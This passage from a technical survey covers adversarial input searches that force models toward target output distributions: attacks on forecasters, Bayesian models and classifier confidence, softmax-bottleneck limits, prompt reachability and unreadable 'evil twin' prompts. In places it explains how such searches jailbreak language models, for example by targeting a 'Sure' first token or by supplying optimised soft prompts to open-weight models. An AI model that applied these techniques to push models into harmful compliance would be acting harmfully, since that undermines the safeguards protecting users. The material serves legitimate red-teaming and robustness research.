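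Running time depends on the model and input length. Skapars and colleagues report about 12 seconds for 1,000 SODA steps on a seven-token input with their 33-million-parameter model. The full 100,000 steps took almost 25 minutes per input on Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion parameters. SODA recovered 86.7% of seven-token inputs on the small model but only 2.9% on the Qwen model. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 was slightly easier to invert at that length than the 85-million-parameter version. Skapars and colleagues consider vocabulary size more important, and Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's.

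## What did attacks on forecasting and Bayesian models show?

Forecasting and regression models also output probability distributions. Their inputs are numbers, so a searcher can change an input slightly and measure the change exactly. Some attacks on these models predate the prompt searches described above. In the simplest models, a searcher can calculate the best achievable match instead of guessing.

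### Moving one statistic of a forecast

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked models that forecast by sampling. These models draw the next value, add it to the history and repeat, much as a language model generates text. The attacker picks a statistic of the forecast and a target for its expected value, then searches for a small change to the past data that moves the expected value to the target.

Their stock-market model read 241 daily prices of a company in the S&P 500 index and forecast the next ten. They measured the size of a change as

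$$\|\delta\|_x = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\right)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is a price and $\delta_i$ is the change to it. A size of 0.016 allows a 1.6% change to one price, or a 0.16% change to each of 100 prices.

In one test, a rule labelled a stock "buy" or "sell" when its expected ten-day return was clearly above or below the average, and the attack tried to force a different label. It succeeded about 80% of the time at size 0.1, which allows a 1% change to each of 100 prices. In another test, a trading strategy bought the ten stocks with the highest forecasts and sold the ten with the lowest. It earned about 0.96% over ten days, but changes of size 0.016 turned the gain into a loss. Dang-Nhu and colleagues computed each target from the stock's actual later return and could alter the price history of every stock, advantages that a real market manipulator would lack.

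The electricity model took a week of hourly consumption as input and forecast the next 24 hours. The attack was meant to raise or lower the forecast for the 18th hour by 50%. An attack of size 1.0 lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the samples, so it usually moved the forecast in the intended direction but often fell well short of the target. Raising forecasts was harder. At size 0.8, the median increase was about 15%, compared with a median decrease of 20%.

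Reparametrisation beat the score-function estimator in both domains. On the buy-or-sell task at size 0.1, it succeeded in 16% more cases.

These attacks control one expected value and don't constrain the rest of the forecast. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack to several statistics at once. It also defined robustness for the whole forecast, requiring that a small change to the input move the distribution at each future time step by less than a set Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Limiting this distance also limits the change in the expected value of any statistic that varies no faster than the forecast value itself, so a defender doesn't have to guess which of these statistics an attacker will choose.

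Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied models that forecast many series together. They changed the forecast for one series by altering a few of the others. They left the target series' own history untouched, so checking that history alone would not reveal the attack.

### A point target and a full target

Arce and colleagues compared two attacks on Bayesian models. Their point attack moves one expected value, such as the predicted mean, to a chosen number, regardless of the distribution's spread or shape. Their distribution attack minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\Vert\, \text{output})$, so it also penalises a wrong spread or shape. Both attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input to at most $\epsilon$.

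Linear regression shows the difference most clearly. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the output distribution for an input $x$ is normal, with

$$\text{mean} = x^\top \mu_n, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 + x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x.$$

Here $\mu_n$ holds the estimated coefficients, and $\Lambda_n$ grows with the amount of training data. The second part of the variance comes from uncertainty about the coefficients. It is small when there is plenty of training data and larger for inputs far from that data. An attacker who controls only the input can't change $\sigma^2$.

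Arce and colleagues used a synthetic dataset of 1,000 observations, 700 of them for training, with two input variables, true coefficients of −1 and 2, and noise variance 1. The point attack aimed for a mean of 3. They report that a change of length 0.2 raised one input's mean from −0.5 to 1.9 and that a length of 0.3 reached the target. Those lengths don't fit their formula. With these coefficients, a change of length 1 moves the mean by at most about 2.24, so reaching 3 from −0.5 takes a length of about 1.6. The direction of the attack does fit the formula, since every input moved parallel to the coefficient vector.

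Now suppose the target is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 0.25, written $N(3, 0.25)$. For an output with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v}{0.25} + \frac{0.25 + (3-m)^2}{2v} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

| | Mean | Variance | KL(target‖output) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | −0.5 | 1.00 | 6.44 |
| Best input | 3 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Target | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |

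When the mean matches the target's, the squared term is zero and the divergence is $\frac{1}{2}\ln 4 + 0.125 - 0.5 \approx 0.32$. No input can do better, because the variance never falls below 1 and any increase above 1 makes the match worse. With 700 training observations, an input of length 2 raises the variance only to about 1.006.

The search removes 95% of the original divergence and matches the target's mean exactly. However, the output puts only 68% of its probability between 2 and 4, compared with about 95% for the target, and a tester who checked only the mean would miss this difference.

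An input could in principle produce the wider target $N(3, 4)$, but it would need a length of about 46, while a typical input in this dataset has a length of about 1.4. Arce and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to quadruple the variance without moving the mean. They switched to a dataset of only 10 observations, where uncertainty about the coefficients is larger, but a budget of 1 was still too small to reach the target. With 1,000 observations and two input variables that were 98% correlated, a budget of 2 raised the variance but also shifted the mean, which was supposed to stay fixed.

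### How much of the divergence is the mean?

On three real datasets, Arce and colleagues set the point attack's target to twice the average response. For the distribution attack, they chose a target with double the mean and four times the variance. The table gives errors as root-mean-square distances between the model's mean and the target mean, and divergences in nats.

| Dataset | Point error, $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | KL to full target, $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
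|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy efficiency | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| California housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Most of the fall in divergence could come from the mean alone, so it does not show that the attack reshaped the whole distribution. For normal distributions, an output with the target's mean and a quarter of its variance is 0.81 nats from the target, so the remaining 80% to 97% of each starting divergence comes from the mean.

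On the housing data, the divergence from the target at budget 0.2 is 0.82, almost exactly the value expected if the attack had corrected the mean and left the variance unchanged. This explanation is inferred from the total divergences. Raising the budget to 0.5 moved the output much further from the original distribution (from 2.85 to 11.35 nats) but no closer to the target.

Attacks on a small Bayesian neural network give better evidence of a change in the distribution's shape. Arce and colleagues imagined a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. With a budget of 0.5, the point attack raised the wine's expected market value from about 1.4 to the target of 3. The distribution attack again aimed for double the mean and four times the variance. With a budget of 0.7, it shifted the mean and noticeably widened the distribution. The probability that the wine's quality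 exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

The experiments also included attackers who knew less about the model. On the wine network, attacks designed using a different architecture or only a third of the training data still worked fairly well for both kinds of target, but both involved a large shift in the mean. In the synthetic regression, where the distribution target changed only the variance, an attacker with different training data and different prior assumptions did not succeed at any budget. Distribution attacks that work on an unfamiliar model may therefore do so mostly by shifting the mean.

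### Changing confidence without changing the answer

An attack can also change a classifier's confidence without changing the class it predicts. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered a model's confidence in images it classified correctly and raised its confidence in images it got wrong. If a change to an image altered the predicted class, their algorithm halved the change and tried again.

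One study tested attacks on image classifiers using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. A user who accepts only predictions above some confidence level should see fewer errors as that level rises. For the model EfficientNetB0, the error rate averaged over all possible cut-offs was 6.9%. An attacker with full access to the model raised this to 55% by changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. Accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but almost all of the most confident fifth of predictions were wrong. Under the same pixel limit, an attacker without access to the model's internals raised the average to 18.5%. The attacker needs to know the correct labels or have a good substitute for them.

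This attack would not change the results of a test that recorded only the predicted class, just as greedy decoding gives the same output for inputs A and B in the earlier example.

Arce and colleagues attacked a model's uncertainty estimates without needing correct labels. They trained a Bayesian network on handwritten digits and also tested it on letters, which were not in its training data. Before the attack, the output entropy was low for digits and high for letters, so a user could use it to filter out unfamiliar images. Raising the entropy for digits with a budget of 0.5 made this filter nearly useless. Lowering the entropy for letters was harder, but the same budget almost erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters.

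In this experiment, the point attack and the distribution attack had the same target when they raised entropy. The point attack represents each class as a vector with a single 1, and the expected value of that vector is the full list of class probabilities, so setting it to one tenth per class specifies the whole distribution. The point attack measured distance from the target by squared error, and the distribution attack used KL divergence. The distribution attack did better on digits, and the two were about equal on letters.

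Uncertainty is sometimes harder to raise than to lower. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found this for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using the links between them. Attacks on the links pushed confidence close to 1, but attempts to lower it stopped far short of a uniform distribution. This was partly because the objective lowered the probability of the most likely class and raised only that of the runner-up. In a ten-class problem, two classes at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a uniform distribution has 2.30. A full target distribution would have specified probabilities for the other eight classes too.

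Attacks aimed only at the label can also change the model's uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that three standard attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. Such attacks may therefore change the rest of the distribution considerably, but the attacker doesn't control how.

### Side effects of a partial target

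Naveiro and colleagues measured such side effects directly when studying edits to training data. They fitted a regression with two correlated input variables to 200 observations. The attacker could delete or duplicate up to 100 observations and wanted to move the estimate of the first coefficient from about 2 to 0.

When the target specified only that coefficient's mean, the attack moved it to 0 but also moved the other coefficient from −0.8 to about 0.7. When the target also held everything else at its original value, the other coefficient moved only to −0.6, but the first stopped at 0.5. The correlation between the variables caused this trade-off. At a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the two targets gave the same result for the first coefficient.

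An attacker sometimes needs only a partial target. In a survey of radon levels in 919 homes, deleting seven homes lowered the expected health cost for a new home from 2,188 to 1,976. This was below the treatment cost of 2,000, so the decision to treat the home was reversed. Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the decision was already close, so the example shows that such reversals are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

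Data editing also has a mathematical advantage over input search. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) proved that $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\Vert\, \text{output})$ is convex in the weights on the observations, if those weights can be fractions. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so if a search converges without reaching the target, no weights within the budget can reach it. The divergence is generally not convex in a model's input, even for linear regression, so a failed input search doesn't show that the target is unreachable.

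### What carries over to language models

The lesson about objectives also applies to prompts. A large fall in KL can come almost entirely from one feature of the distribution, such as the compliance rate, so a researcher who claims to have matched a distribution should report each important feature separately. Language models have limits too, but not the one in the Gaussian example, because they have no fixed noise variance and can give a next token almost all of the probability or very little.

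These tools transfer less well to language models. Reparametrisation needs a workaround when the outputs are discrete tokens, and the divergence between two distributions over whole answers has no simple formula like the one for two normal distributions. An attacker can change a price by 0.16%, but only a soft prompt allows such small changes to a language model's input.

Perturbation budgets are the hardest part of these attacks to replace in prompt searches. A tiny change to a price history should barely affect a sensible forecast, so a large effect is evidence of a fault. Prompt searches often have no such budget, and if the prompt they find asks for something different from the original, a different output distribution may be correct. Counting changed tokens doesn't solve this, since adding "not" can reverse a request.

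## Which output distributions can a language model be made to produce?

In the linear regression example, the minimum divergence could be calculated from the noise variance. Language models have no such simple formula, so researchers mostly choose target distributions and try to match them. The most direct study is *Distribution Prompting*, in which Wang and colleagues examine expressivity, the range of next-token distributions a model can produce. They don't test safety, and none of their targets represents refusal, compliance or any similar behaviour.

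### Random targets are hardest to match at moderate entropy

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, Falcon 7B and Llama 3 8B. They built the targets and searched for five-token prefixes as described earlier, using five starting points. They varied the target entropy from zero to the maximum, $\ln |V|$, in steps of 0.05.

For all four models, the divergence between output and target rose with the target's entropy, peaked at moderate entropy, and fell as the target approached a uniform distribution. On Llama 3.2 1B, soft prompts matched low-entropy targets almost exactly, but at moderate entropy the output was more spread out than the target.

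Hard prompts generally did worse than soft ones, and hybrid prompts improved as more of their positions became soft. Changing the prefix length altered the divergences slightly but not the shape of the curve. Training doesn't explain the shape, because models with random weights produced the same kind of curve. Wang and colleagues suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax step, but they don't establish the cause.

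Two targets with the same entropy can differ in how hard they are to match. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, the maximum entropy is 11.76 nats. A target with half that entropy could divide its probability equally among 358 tokens, or it could give one token 56% and spread the other 44% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that targets with a few dominant "outlier" tokens were easier to match than ordinary random targets of the same entropy, especially when there was only one outlier.

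Distributions that a language model had produced were also easier to match. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B random token sequences, recorded 100 of its next-token distributions, and paired each with a random target of equal entropy. Hard prompts came closer to the model's own distributions than to the random targets, even when entropy was moderate. Since a prompt had produced each of the model's own distributions, any remaining divergence from them must come from the search method or the five-token limit, not the architecture.

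Wang and colleagues then shuffled the model's distributions, assigning the same probabilities to different tokens. Soft prompts still matched these better than random targets of equal entropy. Shuffling removes any sensible relation between the likely tokens, so at least part of the advantage must come from the distribution's shape. Targets taken from other models were also easier to match. To prepare these targets, they dropped the tokens that Llama 3.2 1B lacks and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

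A smaller experiment compared three base models from the Llama and Qwen families with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. The targets were uniform distributions over 100 random nouns, proper nouns, verbs or adjectives. The instruction-tuned versions consistently had higher divergences from the targets, so results from base models may overstate how well the same search would work on a chatbot.

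### What the output layer rules out

One limit follows from the last step of the computation. The model turns its input into a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token:

$$z = Wh$$

Softmax then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities. A prompt can affect the next-token distribution only through $h$, so the scores can vary in at most $d$ independent ways, and $d$ is usually far smaller than the vocabulary size. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit and stated it formally. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes it as a property of standard language models.

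Suppose a model has only the tokens "refuse", "hedge" and "comply", a hidden state of one number, and the matrix rows 1, 0 and −1. The scores are then $h$, 0 and $-h$, which means that

$$\frac{q_{\text{refuse}}}{q_{\text{hedge}}} = \frac{q_{\text{hedge}}}{q_{\text{comply}}} = e^h.$$

This model can't make refusing and complying both likely while keeping hedging rare. For the earlier target of 0.49 refuse, 0.02 hedge and 0.49 comply, no prompt can do better than $h = 0$, which gives each response a probability of one third and a divergence of 0.32 nats. If the hidden state had two numbers, the model could, with a suitable matrix, produce every distribution in which all three probabilities are above zero.

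Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) measured this limit in a closed model in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected full next-token distributions for many prompts until new ones were combinations of those they already had. The number of independent distributions equals the model's hidden size $d$, which they estimated at about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with a vocabulary of about 100,000. A suitable set of $d$ probabilities determines the rest. The model therefore almost certainly cannot match an arbitrary target over the whole vocabulary exactly, although it may come close. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports similar structure in the scores over longer sequences of tokens.

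A larger hidden state doesn't always remove the problem. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, point to word analogies. In many models the rows of $W$ for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. If this held exactly, the scores would add up in the same way for every $h$, and therefore

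$$q_{\text{king}}\, q_{\text{woman}} = q_{\text{queen}}\, q_{\text{man}}.$$

Now suppose the next word should be either "king" or "woman", with equal probability. If each has probability $a$, then the probabilities of "queen" and "man" must have a product of $a^2$, so they add up to at least $2a$. The four probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so $a$ is at most 0.25. The model therefore can't give "king" and "woman" a probability of 0.45 each, however large its hidden state is.

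In real models the parallelogram is only approximate, so the limit is less strict. Chang and McCallum tested its effect by training GPT-2 Small, with its token rows fixed, on 122,000 sentences that mention two related words and end with one of them. In one such sentence, a traveller has visited Paris and Germany, and the missing last word names the favourite. The trained model assigned probabilities of 89% to Paris, 4.5% to France and 3.3% to Germany. With a modified output layer that averages several softmax distributions, the probabilities were 54% for Paris and 39% for Germany.

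They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word more probability. On new pairs at opposite corners of a parallelogram, such as Paris and Germany, the standard layer scored 3.30 and the modified one 2.15. On neighbouring corners, such as Paris and France, the scores were 2.42 and 2.28. The gap is much larger for opposite corners, as the geometry predicts.

The bottleneck matters less when only the most likely token counts. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that, with two or more dimensions, an output layer can in theory represent the correct top token and its probability as precisely as desired, so the bottleneck would not affect greedy decoding. At the other extreme, a hidden state of zero makes every token equally likely, although many models rescale the hidden state and can only approximate this. Both facts fit the ends of Wang and colleagues' curve,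 but Wang's team did not test whether the bottleneck causes the peak in between.

The bottleneck also doesn't seem to cause much error on ordinary text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) measured how often each token follows a given context in the training data, then fitted these frequencies with scores limited to 2,560 dimensions, the hidden dimension of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The fit was far closer than even the largest trained models achieved. This may not hold for a larger sample of contexts, but it suggests that natural distributions have a structure the output layer can represent. There is no reason to expect random targets to share it. Rare tokens may be an exception, since *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) names the bottleneck as a likely source of errors in their probabilities.

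A searcher with access to the weights can work out how much of a miss comes from the output layer. Instead of optimising a prompt, the searcher optimises $h$ directly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln p_v - \sum_v p_v\, w_v^\top h + \ln \sum_v \exp(w_v^\top h)$$

Here $w_v$ is the row of $W$ for token $v$. Because the expression is convex in $h$, the searcher can reliably find its lowest value, and no prompt can get below it. If a prompt search ends close to this value, the remaining mismatch with the target is due to the output layer, but if it ends far above, the mismatch has some other cause.

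### Can a prompt produce the required hidden state?

For soft prompts, the answer is yes in principle. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether a network can produce every possible output vector from some input, a property called surjectivity. Many transformer layers have the form

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN rescales its input to a standard size. Because the input to $f$ is bounded, so is its output, which means that the layer adds a bounded shift to $x$. If $x$ were a single number, $g(x)$ would run continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity and take every value on the way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that GPT-style transformers are surjective whatever their training, so safety training can't remove the property.

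The theorem has limited practical relevance. It applies to freely chosen vectors of any size. It concerns the vectors inside the network, so the output layer's limits still apply. It guarantees that a suitable input exists, but finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

Typed prompts are much more restricted than soft prompts. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 allow about $2^{85}$ different prompts, while five soft vectors for Llama 3.2 1B contain 10,240 adjustable numbers. The model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and producing every combination of their signs would require $2^{2048}$ different prompts, which means prompts of at least 121 tokens. Short typed prompts can therefore reach only a tiny part of what soft prompts can, although this count doesn't rule out any particular target.

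Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied prompts placed before a text that the searcher can't change. They call an output reachable if some prompt makes it the greedy answer. (Under plain sampling the question would be trivial, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.) They first proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and a contribution from the prompt. To reach a target, the prompt has to cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from it. Let $r$ be the size of that part when there is no prompt. A prompt of $k$ tokens can't reach the target if

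$$r > k\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed input vector. Longer prompts rule out fewer targets. This doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, who let every input vector vary without a size limit and study whole transformer blocks.

Bhargava and colleagues then searched for prompts of up to ten tokens on Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, using GCG for prompts of four tokens or more. On 5,000 fixed texts from Wikipedia, the search succeeded over 97% of the time in making the model produce the actual next token. When the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability, the success rate was at least 85%. When the target could come from anywhere in the likelihood ranking, the rate fell to 46% on Falcon 7B.

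Even some of the tokens that were initially least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens that the search reached, initial rank had little relation to the prompt length needed. The search did not reach the other 54% of tokens, but a better search or a longer prompt might. These experiments controlled only which token was most likely. Bhargava and colleagues list control of the whole output distribution as an open problem.

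*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives statistical guarantees for calling an output unreachable. The method divides the possible outcomes into $N$ bins and draws $m$ prompts at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. If at least a share $p of prompts from that distribution lead to a given bin, the chance that all $m$ draws miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such bin is at most $N(1-p)^m$. With ten bins and $p = 1\%$, 528 prompts bring this below 5%. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of prompts from the distribution lead to any given empty bin. A prompt designed to reach that bin could still do so easily.

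Cheng and colleagues' main language experiment shows that the outputs a model can reach depend heavily on the choice of prompts. They asked three small models for stories with a given formality score between 0 and 1, and told the model its score after each attempt. No model covered the whole range within five turns without examples, but Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B did when the first request included five examples. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes most of the range as "provably-not-reachable" for Gemma 3 4B without examples, but this holds only for the kind of prompts tested. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested scores, including 0 and 1.

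### A model small enough to test every prompt

Researchers can rarely tell whether a better prompt exists for a large language model. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, avoided this problem by using models that predict coin flips. A prompt is a short series of flips, and only 65,534 prompts of up to 15 flips exist, so they could try them all. They trained over 1,000 small neural networks and compared them with an ideal predictor that applies Bayes' rule.

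One set of training data came from two equally common coins, which landed heads 20% and 70% of the time. As in the earlier two-coin example, the ideal predictor averages the two biases, so its probability of heads always lies between 0.2 and 0.7:

| Prompt | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|
| 5 heads | 0.699 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 0.691 |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 0.629 |
| 2 heads, 1 tail | 0.611 |
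| 1 head | 0.589 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.484 |

The best prompt for getting 70% heads is a series of all heads, rather than one with 70% heads, because all heads gives the strongest evidence for the 70% coin. No prompt of any length can make this predictor produce 90% heads.

Suppose a model assumes that every series of flips comes from either a 70% heads coin or a 20% heads coin. A prompt can easily bring its prediction for the next flip close to a target of 60% heads, but a long series is harder to match. As the flips accumulate, the prediction settles close to 70%, because the 70% coin fits the data better than the 20% coin. Over 100 flips from a 60% coin, the lowest possible divergence from the target is about 2.3 nats. A prompt can therefore come close to the target for the next token and still miss it for longer answers.

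The result changes if every coin bias is equally common in training. After $a$ heads and $b$ tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+2}.$$

Five heads give 6/7, or about 0.86, and eight heads give exactly 0.9, so this predictor can reach the 90% target that was impossible for the two-coin predictor. A tester who tried every prompt of up to five flips would miss the target on both predictors and couldn't tell whether it was impossible or needed a longer prompt.

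Raising the length limit a little may not show whether longer prompts work better. In some of Wenliang and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt stayed the same as they raised the limit, then suddenly became much longer. They suggest that earlier studies may have found short prompts to work best partly because those studies didn't search enough long ones.

Even an exhaustive search often chose the wrong prompt when it scored prompts on a finite sample from the target. Many prompts are almost equally good, such as four heads (0.697) and five heads (0.699) in the example, and a larger sample didn't always help. When Wenliang and colleagues used real film reviews to rank prompts for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, they needed about 1,700 reviews for a 50% chance of identifying the best candidate. The runners-up match the target nearly as well, so choosing the wrong prompt matters mainly to someone who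 wants to interpret it.

Coin flips are a drastic simplification of language, as Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbots also receive further training that these predictors lack, so the exact limits don't apply to them.

### What a failed search means

A search can miss its target for several reasons, and the final divergence alone doesn't identify which.

| Cause of the miss | Example | How to check |
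|---|---|---|
| The output layer can't represent the target | likely refusal and compliance with rare hedging, in the three-token model | optimise the hidden state directly |
| The model's training rules it out | 90% heads on the two-coin predictor | difficult without knowing the training data |
| The prompt is too short | 90% heads from five flips, after training on every bias | allow much longer prompts |
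| The optimiser failed | a missed target that a known prompt produces | test the search on targets made from known prompts |
| The input must consist of real tokens | a target that only soft prompts match | compare soft and hard prompts |

Only the first check can prove that no prompt reaches the target. If the target specifies a probability for every token, even that proof is weak evidence of safety, because a tester usually cares about the total probability of a category, such as compliance, and many different token distributions give the same total. Even if no prompt produces a particular distribution over 100,000 tokens, some prompt may still make the model comply half or all of the time.

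Wang and colleagues found that moderate-entropy targets are hard to match, but this doesn't obviously protect a model from attack. An attacker who wants a harmful answer can aim for a first token of "Sure" with nearly 100% probability, which is a low-entropy target and so among the easiest to match in their experiments. A failed search for a prompt that produces 50% compliance therefore doesn't show that the model is safe, because another prompt may produce a much higher rate.

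A soft prompt that produces the target distribution shows that the model's weights allow it, but there may be no sequence of real tokens that produces it. Replacing each vector in the soft prompt with the nearest token changes the input a lot and can undo the match. For a model with public weights, the soft prompt may itself be a usable attack, since anyone running the model can supply the vectors directly. A chatbot that accepts only text can be made to produce the distribution only if some typed prompt also produces it, and a tester has to find that prompt separately.

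## What is learned by copying the output distribution of another prompt or model?

If the target is the output distribution of an ordinary prompt, at least one typed input produces it, namely that prompt. A search can then show which other inputs produce nearly the same distribution. Melamed and colleagues found that many of these inputs are unreadable, and they call them "evil twins" of the original prompts. Other researchers have taken the target from an altered copy of the model, or looked for inputs whose output distribution shifts as soon as the model changes.

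### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Melamed and colleagues ran the maximum-likelihood search described earlier on 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, using answers from the open chatbot Vicuna 7B. They compared the results with GPT-4's guesses at the original prompts.

For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3 nats from the original. The search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which has a divergence of 4.4 nats. Searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion reached a lower divergence than the suggestion for 92% of the prompts. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so for 54%, which makes them about as good as GPT-4.

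These divergences reflect wording more than meaning, because KL over whole answers adds up small differences at every token. In a 200-token answer, 16.3 nats would average about 0.08 nats per token. GPT-4's guess for "Name two ways to aerate soil" was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the number of ways. The two prompts ask for much the same information but are 19.4 nats apart.

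Even when a twin is only 4.4 nats from the original prompt, the model can respond to the two very differently. Something it does in every answer to the original might occur in as few as 1.2% of its answers to the twin.

Melamed and colleagues also gave the 100 twins found on Vicuna 7B to 14 models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 (does not answer the original prompt) to 3 (answers it faithfully).

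| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 5 | 24 | 71 |
| Mistral Small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Mistral Medium | 16 | 30 | 54 |
| Mistral Tiny | 24 | 22 | 53 |
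| OpenHermes 13B | 28 | 19 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Most of the twins worked on most of the models, including closed models that were not used in the search. But the ratings only measure whether a response fits the original request, which is a much looser test than matching a distribution. Even Vicuna 7B got the top rating for only 71 of the twins. These searches also started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and some twins still contain telling words such as "stars" or "aerate soil", so the other models may have treated the twins as garbled requests.

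To get readable twins, Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text to the loss. The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens, but the search without the penalty found a closer match for 70% of the prompts. They also removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which did not occur in an English corpus, and this made no significant difference to the match. These failures show a limit of the search, since the original prompt is both readable and a perfect match.

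### What the strange tokens do

Many of the strange tokens in a twin affect the output, not just the few that look meaningful. When Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for unknown text, the output distribution generally changed more for twins than for original prompts. Shuffling the tokens changed the output more for the original than for the twin in practically every pair on the Pythia models, but more for the twin in about three quarters of the pairs on Mistral 7B.

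Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found the tokens easier to explain. They built 208 unreadable ten-token inputs for Pythia 6.9B and could shorten 73% of them without changing the model's answer. They then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones. For 76% of the remaining tokens, at least one replacement left the answer unchanged. But replacing the last token, which usually formed a natural link with the answer's first word, almost always changed the answer. Ordinary prompts behaved in much the same way, and the team could delete 61% of their tokens on average without changing the answer.

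However, these inputs are twins in a weaker sense, since each reproduces a single greedy answer rather than an output distribution. This difference could partly explain why the two studies disagree.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied distribution-matched twins further in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, using 17 open models and a small one that they trained themselves. They deleted one token at a time and found that, in both twins and ordinary prompts, a single token, often a punctuation mark, had far more effect than the rest. Twins contained rarer tokens than ordinary prompts, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart using a few of the model's internal activations. The same method did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from random ones, so the difference doesn't seem to come just from twins being nonsense text. A defender who can see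 the activations might therefore be able to detect twins.

Unreadable text can also carry quite detailed content. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small open models could translate back into English. They gave other models a garbled passage and a readable question about it. When the passages described invented things, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages and 61% for passages with shuffled words and inserted symbols. For simple maths problems, the figures were 53%, 95% and 25%. The garbled text evidently preserves more than keywords but loses a lot of information.

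Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers. These models did about as well as models trained on the normal instructions, but this is weak evidence that they learned from the garbled text, because training on blank instructions could work just as well. On one commonsense test, Llama 3 8B scored 58% after training on garbled instructions, 53% after normal ones and 60% after blank ones.

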